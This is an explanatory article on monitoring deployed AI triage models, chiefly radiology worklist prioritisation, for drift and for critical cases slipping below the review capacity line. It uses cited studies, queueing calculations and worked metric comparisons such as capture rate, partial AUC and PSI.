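# Monitoring deployed AI triage models: how to detect drift and the down-ranking of critical cases between audits

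## How a triage model can get worse unseen between audits

A triage model is a classifier, a program that gives each case a score, and people review the cases in the order set by those scores. Hospitals use such models to move urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's reading list. Banks, security teams and public agencies use them on fraud alerts, intrusion warnings and benefit claims. *Product Classification*, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of medical device types, similarly defines one class of radiology prioritisation software as a device that picks out time-sensitive images for review and gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification.

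Predictive models are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Only some of those tools rank cases in a queue, and the survey did not count them separately.

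An organisation can check a triage model after launch through audits and monitoring. An audit is a periodic, in-depth check, often yearly, against cases whose true outcome people have since established. Monitoring goes on between audits. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 sources from many fields, defines it as continuously observing a system in production by collecting and analysing its data. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) treats the two as separate jobs in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. It advises departments to put one named person in charge of monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director, and separately encourages them to share their audit templates.

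### One scan, from input to review

In *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) studied 11,252 chest CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The scans came from a Chicago academic hospital, before and after it installed a commercial triage tool. After installation, the software analysed each scan first. If it found signs of a clot, the scan moved ahead of everything else on the list, including chest X-rays and other scans that the tool never analysed. A radiologist then read the scan and signed a first report, and a senior radiologist settled the final diagnosis as positive, negative or indeterminate. Scans that the software did not flag later went through the same two steps.

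That final diagnosis is the label, which records whether a case turned out to be critical. A case is critical if reviewing it late causes harm. Somebody has to write that definition down before monitoring starts, because the way borderline cases are labelled changes the figures. In Chicago, radiologists marked 4.6% of the scans after installation as indeterminate, and the researchers counted these as not positive.

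### Threshold or capacity

Two common ways to turn scores into a queue are a fixed threshold and a fixed capacity, and they fail in different ways. With a fixed threshold, every case that scores above a set value is flagged, and the share of cases flagged, called the flag rate, can change from month to month. With a fixed capacity, staff can review only so many cases promptly, so they take the highest scores first until their time runs out. The capacity line is the point in the queue where they stop.

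Suppose a hospital department receives 10,000 cases a month, 100 of them critical, and its staff can promptly review the first 1,000 in the model's queue. The capacity line is the cutoff after those 1,000. The model ranks 90 of the critical cases above the line and down-ranks the other 10, so its capture rate (the share of critical cases above the line) is 90%. A case's rank percentile is its position as a percentage of the queue's length, so the capacity line is at 10% and lower percentages are nearer the top.

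If a software update lowers every score by the same amount, the order of cases doesn't change. A department that works by capacity is unaffected, but one that works by threshold flags fewer cases and no longer flags some critical ones. A surge in critical cases can instead hurt the department that works by capacity. If their number doubles to 200 and the model scores each kind of case as before, a threshold that used to pass 1,000 cases still passes 90% of the critical ones, but now passes about 1,081 cases in all. A department with room for only 1,000 has to leave about 81 of these waiting, and some of them may be critical.

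### What the usual measures measure

Sensitivity is the share of critical cases that the model flags, and a critical case it doesn't flag is a false negative. If the cut-off is the capacity line, sensitivity equals the capture rate and the 10 down-ranked cases are the false negatives. The 90% in the example is realistic, because the manufacturer of the Chicago tool reported a sensitivity of 90.6%. In that test, which supported the tool's clearance, the 95% confidence interval ran from 82.2% to 95.9%, so the tool could plausibly miss anywhere from about one clot in 25 to more than one in six.

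Overall accuracy is close to useless here. In the example, a model that put every critical case below the line could still classify about 99% of all cases correctly, if it wrongly promoted none of the rest. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for conformal prediction, a method that attaches a set of possible answers to each case and guarantees how often that set contains the true one. If the guarantee allows an overall error rate of α, and a share π of cases are critical, then it ensures that the set contains the true answer for only a fraction 1 − α/π of the critical cases. In the paper's lung cancer cohort, 22.8% of patients had the event in question, so a 90% overall guarantee ensured this for only about 56% of them. At the 1% share in the running example, the same guarantee ensures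 nothing for critical cases.

The ranking measure researchers report most often is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen critical case outranks a randomly chosen non-critical one. Random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Ashour (2026) reviewed AI triage in emergency care and found a pooled AUC of 0.874 across four studies of adult patients, but concluded that such figures do not establish superiority at the thresholds that matter in the clinic. For example, if the captured critical cases in the running example hold the top places and the down-ranked ones sit directly under the capacity line, increasing the number down-ranked from 10 to 22 more than doubles the misses but lowers the AUC only from 0.991 to 0.980.

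Calibration is how well a model's scores match real frequencies. Among cases that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.8, 80% turn out to have the condition. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model with an AUC of 0.9 that adds ten percentage points to the predicted risk of every low-risk patient. A patient whose true risk is 0.1% then scores 10.1%, and a department that acts at 10% treats that patient as high-risk. On a threshold-based list, such patients appear alongside the urgent ones.

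### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time, in the cases, the outcomes or the relationship between them, that can make a model worse. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical models degrade, classifies drift by what changes.

A model's inputs can change while their link to the outcome stays the same, which Guan and colleagues call covariate shift. Changes in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations can all cause it, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*. For example, clots might look slightly different on a new scanner's images, so a model trained on the old images scores them lower. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* describes another case, in which a model receives fewer of the laboratory values it relies on most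 after diagnostic screening changes.

Prevalence, the share of cases that are critical, can change too. In the Chicago study, 13.3% of the scans showed a clot before installation and 16.2% after. Even a small rise like this means more critical cases compete for the same prompt places, and it upsets calibration. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a hospital where 20% have it, the model may underestimate the risk.

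The third kind, concept drift, is a change in the relationship between the input and the correct output. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency admissions, mentions changed hospital procedures, after which similar patients have different outcomes. In a triage queue, a new guideline might require same-day treatment for small clots that doctors used to only monitor. The scans and the model's rankings would stay the same, so small clots would remain low in the queue even though they are now critical cases. Concept drift is probably the hardest of the three to detect, since neither the inputs nor the scores have to change.

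Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Guan and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in true outcomes, while Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions. A single event can also cause several kinds of drift at once. Within weeks, COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, how many of them were seriously ill and what their symptoms meant.

The damage from drift varies widely. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several domains, but warns against reading this as the proportion of pathology tools that will degrade. In medicine, drift often seems to harm a model's calibration more than its ranking of cases. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model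 on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Their model forecasts admissions for bed planning and does not order a queue. The mix of presenting complaints differed strongly from the training years in all but one quarter. Yet the AUC averaged 0.875, against 0.860 in training, while the average gap between predicted and observed risk roughly quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.047. Guan and colleagues report the same pattern for models of acute kidney injury over nine years.

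Evidence that a model's ranking is stable is only mildly reassuring for a department that sets its cutoff by capacity. Such a department needs only the order of cases to be right, but the evidence is mostly a stable AUC, which barely changes when a dozen critical cases fall below the cutoff.

### Why nobody notices

A down-ranked case stays in the queue, and no software logs an error. A radiologist eventually opens the scan, finds the clot and reports it correctly. The patient's record then shows a correct diagnosis that came late, and a delay has many innocent explanations, such as a busy morning or a colleague off sick. In Chicago, even with the tool running, the median wait for a first report on a positive scan during working hours was 22 minutes, but one in 40 waited more than 199 minutes. A few more long waits would not stand out. The time stamps were also unreliable, and the researchers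 had to drop 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the recorded end of the scan came after the report.

According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which concerns software that clears X-rays with no radiologist involved, relying on incident reports as a safeguard is likely to be insufficient because people report so few problems with medical devices. Staff have even less to report when a reading is correct but late than when a finding is missed.

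Workload figures can even improve while a model handles critical cases worse. When Li and colleagues adjusted their lung cancer model for a changed prevalence, the share of patients needing human review fell because the system released more patients without review, and some of those patients went on to have the event. Releasing a patient without review is harsher than ranking one low in a queue, but in either setting a manager watching only the workload would see an improvement.

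Guan and colleagues contrast sudden failures, such as an unreadable image that produces a wild score, with gradual decline that may go unnoticed without continuous monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that overall performance can look steady while it falls for one group of patients. Measuring a capture rate also requires labels for the low-ranked cases, and those labels arrive late or take staff time to produce.

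### What a year of slow decline costs

The department in the earlier example has 10,000 cases a month, 100 of them critical, and a capture rate of 90%. If the capture rate starts to fall by one percentage point a month right after an audit, the model down-ranks one more critical case in the first month than before the decline, two more in the second, and so on.

| Month after the audit | Capture rate | Additional critical cases down-ranked that month | Total so far |
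|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 87% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 84% | 6 | 21 |
| 9 | 81% | 9 | 45 |
| 12 | 78% | 12 | 78 |

By the next yearly audit, the model has down-ranked 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78 critical cases on top of the 120 it would have down-ranked anyway at 10 a month. (The capture rate in month 12 is also 78%, but this is a coincidence.)

The total number of extra missed cases grows roughly with the square of the time. If staff discover and correct the decline after six months, the model has missed 21 extra cases, about a quarter of the yearly figure. After three months, it has missed 6. Early detection is hard because the decline is still small. One extra missed case in a month is well within chance variation, which typically moves a monthly count of 90 captured cases by about three in either direction. An audit that pools the whole year can also mislead, because the pooled capture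 rate is 83.5% but the model's current rate has by then fallen to 78%.

### How often anyone monitors deployed models

In a US government survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they did some evaluation or monitoring after implementation, and 58% said they did so for all or most of their models (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). A single check after launch could count towards either figure.

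The research reviews are less encouraging about continuous performance monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that described a monitoring method in usable detail. Only nine reported that anyone had tested or implemented the method in a clinic. Two thirds of the 39 were opinion papers, narrative reviews or simulations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covered 25 reviews up to February 2026 and found that nearly everyone recommends monitoring after deployment, but mature examples from routine care remain sparse. It relies on Andersen and colleagues' count as its clearest evidence, so the two findings are not independent.

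Neither review estimates what share of deployed models is monitored, and hospitals may well do more monitoring than they publish. Still, other evidence also suggests that monitoring is uncommon. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, states in a policy brief that most deployed radiology systems lack robust performance monitoring. Saelmans and colleagues found that developers had updated seven of 56 clinical prediction models in use.

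## What a low place in the queue costs a critical case

When a model ranks a critical case too low, the patient waits longer. How much the delay matters depends on the condition, so a department's written definition of critical cases should also set how long each kind can wait.

### Which cases are critical and how long they can wait

Severity alone is a poor guide to urgency. In an analysis summarised by HealthExec, the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that triage is most valuable for conditions that prompt treatment can still reverse. By this reasoning, an early stroke with faint signs on the scan should come before widespread bleeding into the brain's fluid-filled chambers. The bleeding is graver, but its outlook is dismal from the start, while clot-dissolving drugs can reverse the stroke if the patient gets them soon enough.

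Two published schemes are cruder because they ignore the size of a finding. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes software at a Singapore hospital that sorts chest X-rays into four levels by finding alone. A pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse) counts as critical, fluid around the lung as urgent and a calcification as non-urgent. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) use two radiologists' ranking of eight findings by urgency. They acknowledge that a large area of collapsed lung tissue can be more dangerous than a small pool of fluid, even though the fluid ranks higher.

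In the Chicago study by Thompson and colleagues, 1,060 scans showed a clot in the lung after the hospital installed its triage tool, and radiologists classed 839 of them as acute. A hospital that counts only acute clots as critical has about a fifth fewer critical cases to monitor. The definition of a critical case should also cover urgent conditions that the model cannot detect, because patients with those conditions wait in the same queue.

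How long a scan can wait in the queue depends on how soon treatment must start. Suppose treatment has to start within three hours of the scan, reading the scan takes 10 minutes, and alerting the team and preparing the patient take another 110. The scan can then wait at most 60 minutes before someone opens it.

The department also has to decide when the clock starts and stops. Thompson and colleagues measured from the end of the scan to the first signed report. Sridharan and colleagues started the clock when the radiologist's reading session began, which left out any time the X-ray had already waited, so a 60-minute limit would mean different things in the two hospitals.

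### A simulated X-ray list in Hamburg

Baltruschat and colleagues ran an early test of what happens to the cases a model misses by simulating the chest X-ray worklist of a large university hospital in Hamburg. They used the time stamps of 1,408 real examinations to estimate how fast X-rays arrived and how fast radiologists reported them, and a radiologist's labels on 600 X-rays to estimate how common each finding was. About 3.8% showed a pneumothorax. They then simulated about a million X-rays spanning 11,000 days, using a neural network's measured error rates to determine which findings the AI would catch.

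The results for pneumothorax, the most urgent finding, were as follows. Turnaround time runs from the X-ray to the finished report.

| Order of the list | Mean turnaround (minutes) | Maximum turnaround (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI order | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| AI order, more sensitive setting | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI order with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| Order from a perfect classifier | 30.3 | 320 |

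AI ordering more than halved the mean wait, but the longest wait was almost five hours longer than in arrival order because the network missed 18% of pneumothoraces, which went towards the back of the list. The mean barely reflects these delays. It was only about five minutes longer than with a perfect classifier, while the longest wait was more than 14 hours longer.

In the second AI setting, the network was more sensitive and missed only 5% of pneumothoraces, but the maximum wait went up. At a prevalence of 3.8%, a million X-rays include about 38,000 pneumothoraces, so a 5% miss rate leaves about 1,900 unflagged. Just one of these can set the maximum if it arrives when the queue is long. The more sensitive setting also produced more false alarms, which probably put more X-rays ahead of each missed one.

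As a remedy, Baltruschat and colleagues propose a maximum-wait rule. An X-ray that has waited longer than a set limit moves to the front of the queue, regardless of the AI's result. For pneumothorax, this added about three minutes to the mean and cut the maximum by more than three hours. The paper's conclusion that the rule solves the problem of missed cases is too strong, because only the pneumothorax maximum came close to its level when X-rays were read in order of arrival. For the other seven findings, the maximum stayed 40% to 50% above that level.

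If the permitted wait is too short, most of the list reaches it during a busy spell and gets top priority, which puts the list back in arrival order. A department therefore has to set the permitted wait with its own backlog in mind, though it could shorten it temporarily in an emergency. The rule can also help detect down-ranking. If a critical case reached the front only because its time ran out, the model had down-ranked it, and software can log every such promotion.

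The Hamburg figures probably make the AI look better than it would be in practice. The researchers measured the network's error rates mainly on outpatients and expected it to do worse on the hospital's patients, who were mostly inpatients. The simulated list also emptied every 24 hours. In a hospital with a standing backlog, a missed case could wait much longer.

### Urgent conditions that no AI looks for

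When a model moves a case up the queue, other cases move back, and some of those may be urgent for a reason the model does not detect. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA present multi-QuCAD, a free program they built to estimate this effect. It extends QuCAD, an earlier program for a single AI tool and a single disease.

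Multi-QuCAD models the reading list using queueing theory. It assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that reading times follow an exponential distribution, in which short readings are common and long ones rare. It also assumes that the AI tools make errors independently of one another and don't change how fast radiologists read. Most of the formulas assume a single radiologist, but the simulation can handle more.

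A department with several tools can combine them in two ways. In a priority queue, radiologists read all flagged cases before the rest, in order of arrival. In a hierarchical queue, the department ranks the conditions, and radiologists read cases flagged for the most urgent condition first, then those flagged for the next one. The hierarchical queue saves more time for the top condition, but cases of the lower-ranked conditions wait longer than they would in a priority queue.

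Mastrianni and colleagues tried both kinds of queue on brain scans with three conditions. One AI tool looked for a blocked large artery and another for a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed beneath the brain's outer membrane. Neither looked for a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain, which the researchers ranked as more urgent than the subdural kind. Patients with the first two conditions waited less than with no AI, but those with a subarachnoid haemorrhage waited considerably longer. The increase was about the same in both kinds of queue.

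The paper's inputs and formulas give average waits for a radiologist who spends 30 minutes on each scan, is busy 80% of the time and finishes each scan before starting another. If scans are read in arrival order, everyone waits 120 minutes on average. In a priority queue with only the artery tool installed, patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait about 126 minutes. With both tools, they wait about 140 minutes, while patients with a blocked artery wait about 38.

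Installing the second tool does not change the accuracy of the first, so checking each tool only on its own target would miss the extra delay. The subdural tool also analyses the type of scan on which subarachnoid bleeds appear, and some of its false alarms move patients with those bleeds up the queue. An update that made the tool more specific would reduce these false alarms, but those patients would then wait longer.

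Nobody has yet tested multi-QuCAD against real waiting times, partly because that would require knowing every condition on a reading list. The single-tool version has had one such test, on the Chicago data. It predicted a saving of 29.6 minutes for patients with a clot during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times, while Thompson and colleagues observed 22.2 and 2.8 minutes. The agreement is encouraging, but the confidence interval for the 22.2-minute saving ran from 6 to 39 minutes.

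### What happened in real departments

Recent studies of AI-ordered lists mostly report averages for the condition the AI targets. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is the largest, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays from primary care, with AI prioritisation switched on or off by day. Staff could see the AI's findings on all days, so only the prioritisation differed.

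Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47.0 to 34.1 hours. But it made no significant difference to the time to a CT scan, with a median of 53 days in both groups, or to a lung cancer diagnosis, with medians of 44 and 46 days. Patients who moved up the reporting queue still had to queue for the scanner. England's lung cancer pathway allows at most 72 hours between a suspicious X-ray and a CT scan. On days with prioritisation, 241 scans met this limit, compared with 236 on days without.

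A low place in the queue may also have delayed diagnosis only slightly in that setting. Among patients with cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 38 days when the AI and the radiologist both called the X-ray abnormal, 50 days when only the radiologist did, and 177 days when both called it normal. So the delay was perhaps a week or two when only the AI missed the finding, but months when the radiologist missed it too. The evidence for the shorter delay is thin, because it rests on 22 patients, the difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis pooled days with and without prioritisation.

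A Glasgow trial with software from the same company reordered the list, but it also changed clinicians' workflow and restructured the service. A speaker for the project told Futurescot that the new tool and these other changes had together shortened the pathway, and that some patients got their CT scan the same day.

The Singapore study found a far larger effect, but ordering explains only part of it. Eight radiologists read the same 1,054 X-rays twice, first in arrival order and later in AI order with a second AI feature that drafted their reports. The median time for critical X-rays, of which there were only 28, fell from 563 to 19 minutes. The median for normal X-rays also fell, from 672 to 64 minutes, and reordering alone could not have sped up both groups. The gap between 19 and 64 minutes is a better measure of the effect of ordering.

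*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a systematic review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which tools that reordered the list cut turnaround time by 43.7% and tools that only displayed an alert cut it by 7.6%. Reordering probably does more harm to the cases a tool misses, because an alert leaves unflagged cases roughly where they were. The summary lists the handling of missed cases as an open question.

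The Chicago data are among the few that include the slowest cases. In working hours, the mean turnaround for scans with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes after installation, and the 97.5th percentile, the time that only one case in 40 exceeds, fell from 425 to 199 minutes. So the slowest cases can also get faster, though the Hamburg maximums might suggest otherwise. Outside working hours, the mean fell by 2.8 minutes, which could easily be chance, while the 97.5th percentile rose from 175 to 186 minutes. That rise could also be chance, but a report of the mean alone would have shown a small improvement and missed it.

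Down-ranking existed before AI, so a fair assessment compares a model with the queue it replaced. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, a study of 848 stomach biopsies in Wales, found six of the 40 cancers in the routine queue. The median wait for a report in that queue was up to 26 working days, depending on the site. In a simulation, the AI moved all six to the front.

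### Why the mean hides down-ranking

A small example shows how little an average reacts when a model gets worse. One person reads cases that arrive at random, and the reading times are exponential with a mean of 10 minutes. The reader's load, the share of time spent reading, is 80%. The model moves 10% of cases to the front, and the reader finishes the current case before taking the next. The formulas in Mastrianni and colleagues then reduce to three mean waits:

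- prioritised cases: R / (1 − ρ₁)
- all other cases: R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]
- every case, if the reader works in arrival order: R / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the load, 0.8, and ρ₁ is the part of it that comes from prioritised cases, 0.08. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the reader to finish the current case. The reader is busy 80% of the time and, because reading times are exponentially distributed, has an average of 10 minutes left on the current case when busy, so R is 0.8 × 10 = 8 minutes. Prioritised cases therefore wait an average of 8 / 0.92 = 8.7 minutes, and the others wait 8 / (0.92 × 0.2) = 43.5 minutes. If all cases were read in arrival order, the average wait would be 8 / 0.2 = 40 minutes.

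The model prioritises some critical cases and misses others, so their mean wait depends on the share it captures. For a single AI tool, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, weight the waits of the two groups by the model's sensitivity, here called the capture rate. If prioritised cases wait 8.7 minutes on average and missed cases wait 43.5, a capture rate of 90% gives a mean wait of 0.9 × 8.7 + 0.1 × 43.5 = 12.2 minutes. Thompson, Levine and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to any algorithm that prioritises a queue with a yes-or-no output.

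If the capture rate falls to 70% while the model still prioritises 10% of all cases, the number it fails to prioritise triples, from 10 to 30 in every 100 critical cases. The mean wait across all critical cases rises only to 19.1 minutes, less than half the mean in arrival order. A manager who compares this mean with the one from before AI would conclude that the model still works well. The mean would stay below 40 minutes until the capture rate fell to 10%, the rate a model would achieve by promoting cases at random.

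A slow decline is even harder to see in this figure. Each percentage point of lost capture adds about 21 seconds to the mean. The median, which most of the studies above report, rises only from just under 6 minutes to about 7, because the model still catches the typical critical case.

The effect on the longest waits is much larger. The same queueing model gives the distribution of waits, and therefore the number of critical cases that exceed the 60-minute limit from the earlier example. The table also repeats the calculation for a reader who is busy 95% of the time. At that load, prioritised cases wait 10.5 minutes on average and the others wait 210 minutes.

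| Load | Order of the list | Mean wait of critical cases (minutes) | Critical cases over 60 minutes, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Arrival order | 40 | 24 |
| 80% | Model, 90% capture | 12.2 | 3 |
| 80% | Model, 70% capture | 19.1 | 8 |
| 95% | Arrival order | 190 | 70 |
| 95% | Model, 90% capture | 30.4 | 8 |
| 95% | Model, 70% capture | 70.3 | 22 |

At 80% load, the fall in capture raises the mean wait by a little over half but nearly triples the number of critical cases over the limit. The 95th percentile doubles, from 43 to 86 minutes. At 95% load, a missed case waits three and a half hours on average, so the same decline in the model causes much longer delays. Real lists have several readers, busy mornings and staff who spot urgent requests themselves, so the exact minutes won't apply to any particular hospital.

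### Which delay figures to track

The most useful delay figure is the number of critical cases that waited longer than the tolerable delay, reported next to the total number of critical cases. It relates directly to harm and can be understood without knowing statistics. If a department has set different limits for different conditions, it should count each condition separately, including those that no AI looks for.

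A high percentile, such as the 95th, shows how late the slowest cases were. It is steadier than the maximum, which depends on a single case and tends to grow with the number of cases in the sample. With 100 critical cases a month, the 95th percentile still depends on the slowest five, so small departments may need to pool several months. Working hours and nights should have separate figures because Chicago's results differed so much between the two. The mean and median can stay in the report as measures of how well the service runs, but they are unsuitable as alarms.

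A monthly report that covers only finished cases leaves out those still unread at the end of the month, which may include the longest waits of all. The simplest fix is to group cases by the month they arrived and update earlier months as late results come in.

Even if delays are recorded accurately, a rise in the number of critical cases over the limit can mean either that the model has got worse or that the department is short of staff. In the table, a model with 90% capture and a very busy reader leaves 8 critical cases in 100 over the limit, and so does a model with 70% capture and a less busy reader. To tell the two causes apart, a department has to record the load alongside the delays and measure the capture rate, which depends on where the model placed the critical cases, not on how fast anyone read them.

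## Metrics that show critical cases slipping down the order

Several popular measures of where a model places critical cases in its queue barely change when those cases fall below the capacity line.

We can test these metrics on the department from the earlier examples, which has 10,000 cases, 100 of them critical, and a capacity line at 10%. The model puts 90 of the critical cases at the 3% mark and the other 10 at 20%. After a software update, 20 of the 90 slip to 15%, below the line, and the rest of the order stays the same. The department has scored the same 10,000 cases with both versions, so it can compare the two orders directly. In the calculations, a case at the 3% mark has 3% of the non-critical cases ahead of it.

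### Measures of where the critical cases are

The capture rate at capacity, which researchers call recall at k, is the most direct measure:

capture rate = critical cases among the first k / all critical cases

Here k is 1,000, the department's capacity, and the denominator includes critical cases far down the queue, which the department first has to find.

The capture rate changes only when a case crosses the cutoff. All 90 captured cases could slide from 3% to 9% of the way down the list without affecting it, although another small slide would then put them all below the cutoff. A case at 11% also counts the same as one at 95%. If k is the actual capacity, the capture rate depends on staffing too. On a day when staff get through only 250 cases, it is 0% with either version of the model. A department should therefore also calculate it at a k that stays the same from month to month.

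The rank percentiles of the confirmed critical cases fill some of these gaps. The department sorts these cases by their place in the queue and records the median, the 90th percentile (the place by which 90% of them have appeared) and the worst place. As with waiting times, the median hardly changes when a minority of cases slip, and the worst place depends on a single case.

The 90th percentile is more useful, rising from 3% to 15% in the example, but it can also miss a change. If the old version had down-ranked 11 critical cases instead of 10, the 90th percentile would have been 20% both before and after the update, because the 90th case in the sorted list would have been one of those 11 each time. Plotting every case's place avoids this problem, and 100 points fit easily on one chart.

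The share of critical cases in the bottom half of the queue checks for gross errors. A random order would put 50% of them there, and a good model puts almost none. Any critical case there deserves individual review, because the model scored it as less urgent than most of the harmless ones. This share misses smaller slips. If critical cases move from 3% to 15% of the way down the queue, it stays at zero.

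### AUC and partial AUC

The AUC can also be written in terms of places in the queue:

AUC = 1 − average share of the non-critical cases that are ahead of a critical case

A critical case that slips 12 percentage points down the order lowers the AUC by the same amount wherever it starts. This is a weakness because a slip from 3% to 15% crosses the capacity line, yet it counts no more than a slip from 60% to 72%.

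The partial AUC covers only the top of the queue. Suppose someone goes down the list until they have passed 10% of the non-critical cases and, after each non-critical case, records the share of all critical cases seen so far. The partial AUC is the average of those shares. With the old version, the share is zero for the first 3% of non-critical cases and 90% for the next 7%, so the average is 0.63. With the new version, it is 0.49.

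The partial AUC can give early warning because, unlike the capture rate, it falls when critical cases move down towards the cutoff. If all 90 moved from 3% to 9%, it would drop from 0.63 to 0.09 while the capture rate stayed at 90%. Cases already below the cutoff don't affect it. Figures from two programs may not be comparable, because some software rescales the partial AUC so that a random order scores 0.5. This turns 0.63 and 0.49 into 0.81 and 0.73.

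### Measures that compare two orders

Kendall's tau, top-k overlap and rank-biased overlap measure how similar two rankings of the same cases are. They can compare two versions of a model, but not January's queue with February's, because the two queues contain different patients. None of them requires labels, which makes them easy to compute but also means that they give a critical case no more weight than any other.

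Kendall's tau is based on pairs of cases. If D pairs are in opposite order in the two lists, and each list has N cases, then

τ = 1 − 2D / [N(N − 1)/2]

A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. The top-k overlap is the share of cases in the first k places of one list that are also in the first k places of the other. It measures how many cases left the top k but not which ones, so it is the same whether 20 scans showing clots dropped out or 20 harmless scans with nearly tied scores did.

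Rank-biased overlap (RBO) averages the overlap at every depth of the list, with more weight near the top:

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (share of the first d places in common)

The sum runs over all depths d. The user chooses p, which sets how quickly the weights shrink. With p = 0.999, about 63% of the weight is on depths of 1,000 or less, which suits the example, but a different p gives a different result.

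RBO can also be low for harmless reasons. *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models* (Jones, Deligianni and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare which patient data several models relied on most. For models of death from any cause, the agreement was 0.36, but grouping closely correlated variables raised it to 0.66. The models had partly relied on different variables that carried the same information. Similarly, two cases with almost equal scores can swap places in a queue without harm.

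### Measures of the scores alone

The flag rate is the share of all cases that score above a fixed threshold. Calculating it requires no labels or second ranking of the same cases, but it stays the same if a critical case drops below the threshold and a harmless one rises above it. If a department sets its cutoff by capacity, for example by reviewing the top 10% of cases, the share above that cutoff is always 10%, so the flag rate is informative only with a fixed score threshold.

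The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring, compares the whole distribution of scores with a baseline. The department divides the baseline scores into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of cases, and then counts how many current cases fall into each bin:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the current share of cases in bin i and bᵢ is the baseline share. PSI is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and a common alarm level is 0.2. PSI measures how much the scores have shifted, but not whether the shift is justified. A real surge in critical cases raises PSI even if the model ranks every one of them correctly.

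### All the measures on one example

The table shows each measure's value for the update that pushed 20 critical cases below the line. The last four rows compare two sets of ranks or scores, so their "before" column shows the value they would have if nothing had changed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate at capacity | 90% | 70% |
| Rank percentile of critical cases, median | 3% | 3% |
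| Rank percentile of critical cases, 90th percentile | 3% | 15% |
| Rank percentile of critical cases, worst | 20% | 20% |
| Critical cases in the bottom half | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| Partial AUC, first 10% | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Flag rate, threshold at the old capacity line | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.999 |
| Top-1,000 overlap | 100% | 98% |
| RBO, p = 0.999 | 1 | 0.986 |
| PSI, ten bins | 0 | 0.0001 |

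The number of missed critical cases has tripled, from 10 to 30, but the 20 cases that moved are only 0.2% of the queue. Each metric shows a different change because each uses a different total. The capture rate uses the 100 critical cases, so it fell by 20 percentage points. Each of the 20 cases fell behind 1,188 non-critical cases, which reversed the order of about 24,000 pairs. The AUC uses the 990,000 pairs of one critical and one non-critical case, so about 2.4% of its pairs changed and it fell by 0.024. Kendall's tau uses all 50 million pairs in the queue, of which about 0.05% changed.

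PSI performs worst. Two months of 10,000 cases each, with no drift, would typically differ by a PSI of about 0.002 by chance, more than 20 times the PSI the update produces. If the other bins grew in proportion, the share of cases scoring in the old top tenth would have to fall from 10% to just over 1% for PSI to reach the alarm level of 0.2.

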